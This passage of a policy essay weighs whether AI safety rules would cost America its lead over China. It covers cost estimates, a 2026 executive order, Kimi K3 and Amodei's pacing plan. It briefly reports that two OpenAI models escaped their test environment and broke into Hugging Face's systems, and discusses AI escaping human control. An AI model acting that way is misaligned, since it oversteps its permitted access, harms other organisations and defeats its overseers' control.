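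In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in late 2025, Alexander estimated the cost of laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These would have the largest developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. Two nonprofits that do such testing, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate, and he allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to that cost.

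People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If America could train a model ten times the size of China's best without the rules, it could train one about 9.8 times the size with them.

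These are percentages of training cost and don't convert directly into time. As an illustration, though, if the rules slowed American companies by the same 1 to 2 percent, the companies would lose 4 to 7 days a year. Even if China lost no time to its own rules, those delays would take at least twelve years to use up a three-month lead.

Alexander's figures also allow a rough conversion from cost to time. He estimates that ten times as much compute is worth a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of compute, raising training costs by a factor of *k* shortens it by log₁₀(*k*) × (one to two years). A 2 percent increase (*k* = 1.02) would shorten it by about 3 to 6 days.

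By the same formula, the burden of safety rules would matter if it doubled the cost of training. That would lose about four to seven months, most or all of the lead Sacks described. Alexander admits this could happen if each rule cost ten times what he thinks and there were ten such rules. For comparison, he cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that large chip sales to China could cut the American advantage in compute to about twofold. Falling from tenfold to twofold would lose roughly 8 to 17 months. Alexander therefore finds it odd that Sacks cites the race to oppose safety rules while working to loosen export controls.

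Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon and is not the Krishnan at the White House, objected in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that safety work can't be neatly separated from the rest of a company. He argued that engineers have to wait for approval and try fewer things in a month. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, he noted, and they slow the business by far more than 2.5 percent. He conceded that Facebook presumably thinks the lawyers prevent enough trouble to be worth it. He also wondered whether the young researchers AI companies want to hire would put up with more compliance. A reader with many friends in the field replied that most of them wanted to build AGI with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic.

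Krishnan is right that the direct expense understates the cost. But he criticised the estimate by comparing $25 million with $25 billion, a ratio of 0.1 percent, and Alexander had already multiplied that by ten to cover friction and delay. They disagree about whether multiplying by ten is enough. Alexander got that number from asking around, and Krishnan offers no other number. Krishnan also says that the big AI companies already spend heavily on such tests, so a law requiring them might add less cost than Alexander assumed.

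A rule would be a much bigger burden if it made companies wait. They can run tests while they work on other things, but a ninety-day government review takes ninety days however little it costs. Rules about how people use AI would also be a bigger burden. Colorado's AI Act requires institutions that make decisions with AI to assess their systems for discrimination every year, notify the people affected, and let them appeal. Alexander thinks this sort of law could do real damage, because China hopes to make up for slightly worse models by adopting them faster in factories, schools and drones. His figure of 1 to 2 percent covers only rules for the companies that train the largest models.

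Even a delay of a few days could matter if the race were close enough. Krishnan describes a case in which AI improves itself, the first country to reach superintelligence wins permanently, and China is right behind, so any real slowdown would be a disaster. If AI stays mundane, he says, losing means America becomes like Europe, which is "not that bad". So the objection about lost time is strongest in a fast takeoff, which Sacks says is not happening and in which Alexander thinks alignment is hardest.

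## The dispute in 2026, and the case between ordinary and world-deciding

In January 2026 Sacks was mainly worried about state AI laws. Bove reported that he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that America could lose the race if it had "1,200 different AI laws in the states". He also called the country's pessimism about AI a self-inflicted injury. He cited a survey in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI would do more good than harm, against 39 percent in the United States.

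In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could carry out cyberattacks on its own and at scale. The company at first gave access only to selected partners, and the government vetoed some of its plans to add more. After that, few people in Washington could say that AI was just another useful tool.

### "An FDA for AI"

The White House drafted an executive order on the most advanced models, but Trump called off the signing on 21 May because he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to the newsletter post *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers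 before they release such models more broadly. Officials use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covers. They can then have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days.

Six days later Sacks, who had given up the title of AI czar but still advised Trump, said America could lose the race "if you try to have an FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. He said America led China by six to nine months, so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He compared the fear of AI to the fear of climate change, said he saw very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and complained of a moral panic. In the same interview he described Mythos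 as "at the level of a cyber weapon".

A person can believe that American companies are making cyber weapons and still doubt that the world is about to end, and Sacks said he was open to evidence of real problems. But if the companies are making such weapons, the United States has stronger reasons both to stay ahead of China and to check what those companies are about to release. In the terms used earlier, both *L*, the harm from losing the race, and *D*, the harm from an AI disaster, go up.

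Sacks was arguing against a position that some people actually held. Tech Policy Press reported that some of the administration's own officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an FDA for AI. Soon after his interview, Anthropic, which made Mythos, proposed that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. In 2025 Senator Schatz could say that nobody on his side wanted approval in advance, but Anthropic's proposal a year later came close to it. This casts doubt on the premise that safety rules would cause a delay of a few months at most, because a regulator that can block a model can hold it back indefinitely.

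By Sacks's own figures, releasing every American model 90 days late would cut a lead of six to nine months in released models to roughly three to six. The lead would shrink only once, because companies could train the next model while officials examined the last one. A 30-day wait would shorten it by a month at most, and Sacks told reporters that the shorter period would let companies comply without delaying releases. "Every month counts" is therefore a fair objection to the first draft and to an agency that can block releases, but a weak one to the order Trump signed.

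Mowshowitz thought the order created a licensing system in practice, since no leading company would dare to stay out. He disliked the secrecy but preferred the order to nothing. He was scornful of Sacks's claim that the order would not grow into an FDA for AI because Trump would never allow that. Sacks had opposed other proposals because they might grow, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. Someone who expected superintelligence before then might not worry about the next president, but Sacks doesn't expect it.

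### Kimi K3

On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model, Kimi K3, that beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run it. The next day Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. He blamed bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models in advance. He repeated the comparison with the internet and said America could address risks "in a targeted way".

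Sacks was right that other countries would not follow American rules, and Moonshot did not submit K3 to the White House for review. But K3 was poor evidence that America had lost its lead because of rules, because federal agencies still had about two weeks to finish designing the review that Trump had ordered in June. The informal limits on Mythos support Sacks's argument better, since they kept the strongest American model away from most customers.

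Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the best American models, and more likely six. He thought the gap was the smallest yet, though a preliminary score put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. He also thought Moonshot had trained it partly on the output of Anthropic's models, a practice called distillation. When a rival learns by copying, releasing better models sooner also helps the rival. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that OpenAI helped a rival this way when it released o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later.

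In the same post Mowshowitz wrote that people who exaggerate Chinese progress often want "to argue against all AI regulations". He called it "actively suicidal" to respond to better Chinese models by selling China the chips to build still better ones. He also said that many accelerationists lack a coherent picture of the world, which sounds like the old charge, but he explained that they "don't take AGI seriously and mostly want to build cool things". If so, they hold only one of the two contradictory beliefs, that AI is ordinary. They may be careless or insincere when they talk about the race, but they don't really think the winner will rule the future.

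### How much the administration conceded

Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, thinks the Trump administration had also believed only that half. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, he told Mallaby that before Mythos the administration saw AI as a normal technology, exciting and good for growth. Andreessen was advising it that all was well. Mallaby called the change in April a "180". Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* (2026) argues that the June order was not a reversal, because section 3(c) states that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval.

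These accounts fit together if the administration changed its mind about AI but not about compulsory rules. By asking to see advanced AI models a month early, which they don't ask of ordinary software, officials gave up the claim that AI is too ordinary for special treatment. They did not concede that AI might escape human control, since their test covers only hacking, and a model that helps criminals hack is still following someone's instructions. The change also doesn't show that the earlier position was inconsistent, because an official who thought AI was ordinary in 2025 had good reason to reconsider after seeing Mythos. Cruz shifted too, saying after Trump signed the order that Congress had to deal with catastrophic risk without ceding ground to China.

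In September Amodei, Altman and Musk called on the industry to slow down. Two days later Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). Trump was not calling AI ordinary, because an ordinary technology would hardly need the president as a guardrail. He was asking people to trust his judgement in place of rules. But a president can act only on dangers that someone has found, and finding them takes the kind of testing that the rules would require.

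Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, defended Trump's slogan and said a country could win by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thought Amodei's plan, with inspectors inside AI companies and tests before each release, threatened both. He has a point about open weights, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and China's Qwen had three billion downloads in six months. But safety advocates expect the greatest danger from superintelligence, so anyone who wants America to reach it first needs a plan for controlling it.

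### AI as an industrial revolution

Opponents of rules can give a better answer to the dilemma by arguing that AI may be neither ordinary nor beyond human control. It could give the countries that have it the kind of advantage that factories and steam power gave Britain, and still follow instructions.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described this view in *Contra Scott on SURA* (28 November 2026). Some people, he wrote, expect AI to be "only" a revolution on the scale of the industrial revolution or the internet. He called even that utterly world-changing, as people outside Europe found out in the nineteenth century when their opponents had industrialised and they had not. British steamships, for example, helped defeat China in the First Opium War. Buterin, who is not an ally of the accelerationists, thinks that people who hold this view will naturally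 want all of humanity to share AI, so that a small group in one country can't decide who gets second-class treatment. But an American could conclude from the same history that the United States must never be left behind.

This is a strong reply to Alexander's example of electricity, because industrial powers ruled much of the world before their technology spread. Alexander allowed for some of this in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, writing that an ordinary technology "might tip the balance of a badly timed war". A country that loses one war can lose its independence, even if it could have caught up twenty years later.

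The formal contradiction then disappears. A person can put *L* very high, because a rival with much better AI could dominate other countries, and put *D* much lower, because they expect people to stay in control of the machines and AI not to wipe out humanity. If both views can be true, the dilemma's first premise, that AI must either decide the world's future or be ordinary, is false.

The history is weaker evidence that a safety rule would let China win the race. The countries that industrial powers conquered were often generations behind, while China is perhaps half a year behind in AI models. For the comparison to hold, that gap would have to grow to decades. A self-improving AI might widen it that much, but it would also bring back the danger of losing control. A shortage of chips in China is a more plausible cause. Schneider told Mallaby that the rest of the world has 10 to 12 times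 as much computing power as China, and that over ten years the amount of AI a country can run will probably matter more than who has the best model. If he is right, people who fear an industrial gap should care much more about power plants and export controls than about a 30-day review.

People can also do great harm with a technology that obeys them. Mowshowitz expected at most modest disruption from K3, but he put the chance that the world would regret its release at about 10 percent and the chance that the release was a serious mistake at about 2 percent. Those are guesses about a single model, which he ranked well below Mythos. As Arbel and Tokson point out, every advanced economy regulates medicines, coal plants, toxic chemicals and cars while trying to lead in making them. They think a lead in AI is worth having but no different in kind from a lead in other industries. A believer in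 the industrial comparison would say Arbel and Tokson understate the possible consequences of losing.

The earlier calculation still works if the believer is right. Suppose losing the race would be ten times as bad as an AI disaster. A rule that lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point is then worth having unless it raises the chance of losing by more than a tenth of a point. A rule that delayed American companies by many months could fail this test, but one that delayed them by a few days, as Alexander estimated for the transparency laws, would probably pass.

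The industrial comparison also depends on AI becoming powerful enough to change the balance between nations but not powerful enough to escape human control. Arbel and Tokson give a reason to expect a limit: self-improving AI may run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Others doubt that anyone can predict where the limit is. After AI produced new results in cryptography, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, wrote that anyone who says AI will do only a certain list of things "is reasoning from a bad premise". In July two OpenAI models, neither of them superintelligent, had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which at first suspected a foreign government. A government counting on AI to stay under control has good reason to keep testing whether it does.

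Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect people to stay in control of AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they are sceptical about superintelligence and argue that even a transformative AI will take effect slowly, because people and organisations change slowly. They still want governments to make society more resilient to harm from AI, so people can reject the predictions of superintelligence and still want governments to prepare. On their view, a few months' lead in models also matters less, because a country gains from AI only as fast as its hospitals, factories and offices learn to use it.

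### The charge against Amodei

By then critics were making a similar charge against people who fear AI. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei warned that AI could escape human control and called for a slowdown. But he said that democracies could slow down only as far as American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allowed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees a contradiction between Amodei's warning that AI may overturn everything and his assumption, when he writes about China, that AI will obey familiar governments in a familiar world. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

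Amodei answers part of this, since he fears both a Chinese AI that disobeys and one that obeys. He wrote that the Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". Even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, he wrote, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

His position also differs from the one Alexander first complained about, in which the race was a reason to dismiss safety rules and the danger was treated as small. Amodei accepts the danger, wants rules, and puts both *L* and *D* very high. Because this leaves him with a painful trade-off, he proposes slowing down by no more than the lead, so that China never gets ahead. If Mowshowitz's guess about K3 is right, this would provide around six months, and nobody knows whether that is enough to make a superintelligence safe.

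The plan also requires someone to measure the lead, and Bauschard argues persuasively that this is hard. America might have the better model while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and schools. He also cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI work, if it thought American companies were about to reach AGI. In that case, a larger lead could make war more likely.

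Amodei's weakest claim is that American companies are carefully preventing alignment risks. He made it about two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. If an American superintelligence might escape too, an American victory is less valuable than he supposes. *L*, the harm from China winning compared with America winning, is smaller if AI could end up in charge whichever country wins.

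Buterin makes a related charge against Alexander himself. Alexander had argued against telling worried employees to quit AI companies and raise the alarm. If governments and companies won't agree to a pause, he wants the companies most concerned about alignment to get as far ahead as they can, stop near the dangerous point, and use their lead to work on safety. Buterin says this is functionally the same as the jingoistic plan, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys race to build something dangerous first. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander said his first choice was a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second was a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that the companies might not agree on one.

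The two plans differ only if the leading companies actually stop, and until then outsiders have to judge the companies by smaller actions. At the end of November, Amodei published a second essay listing five things he wanted in AI legislation and describing steps Anthropic had already taken on its own.
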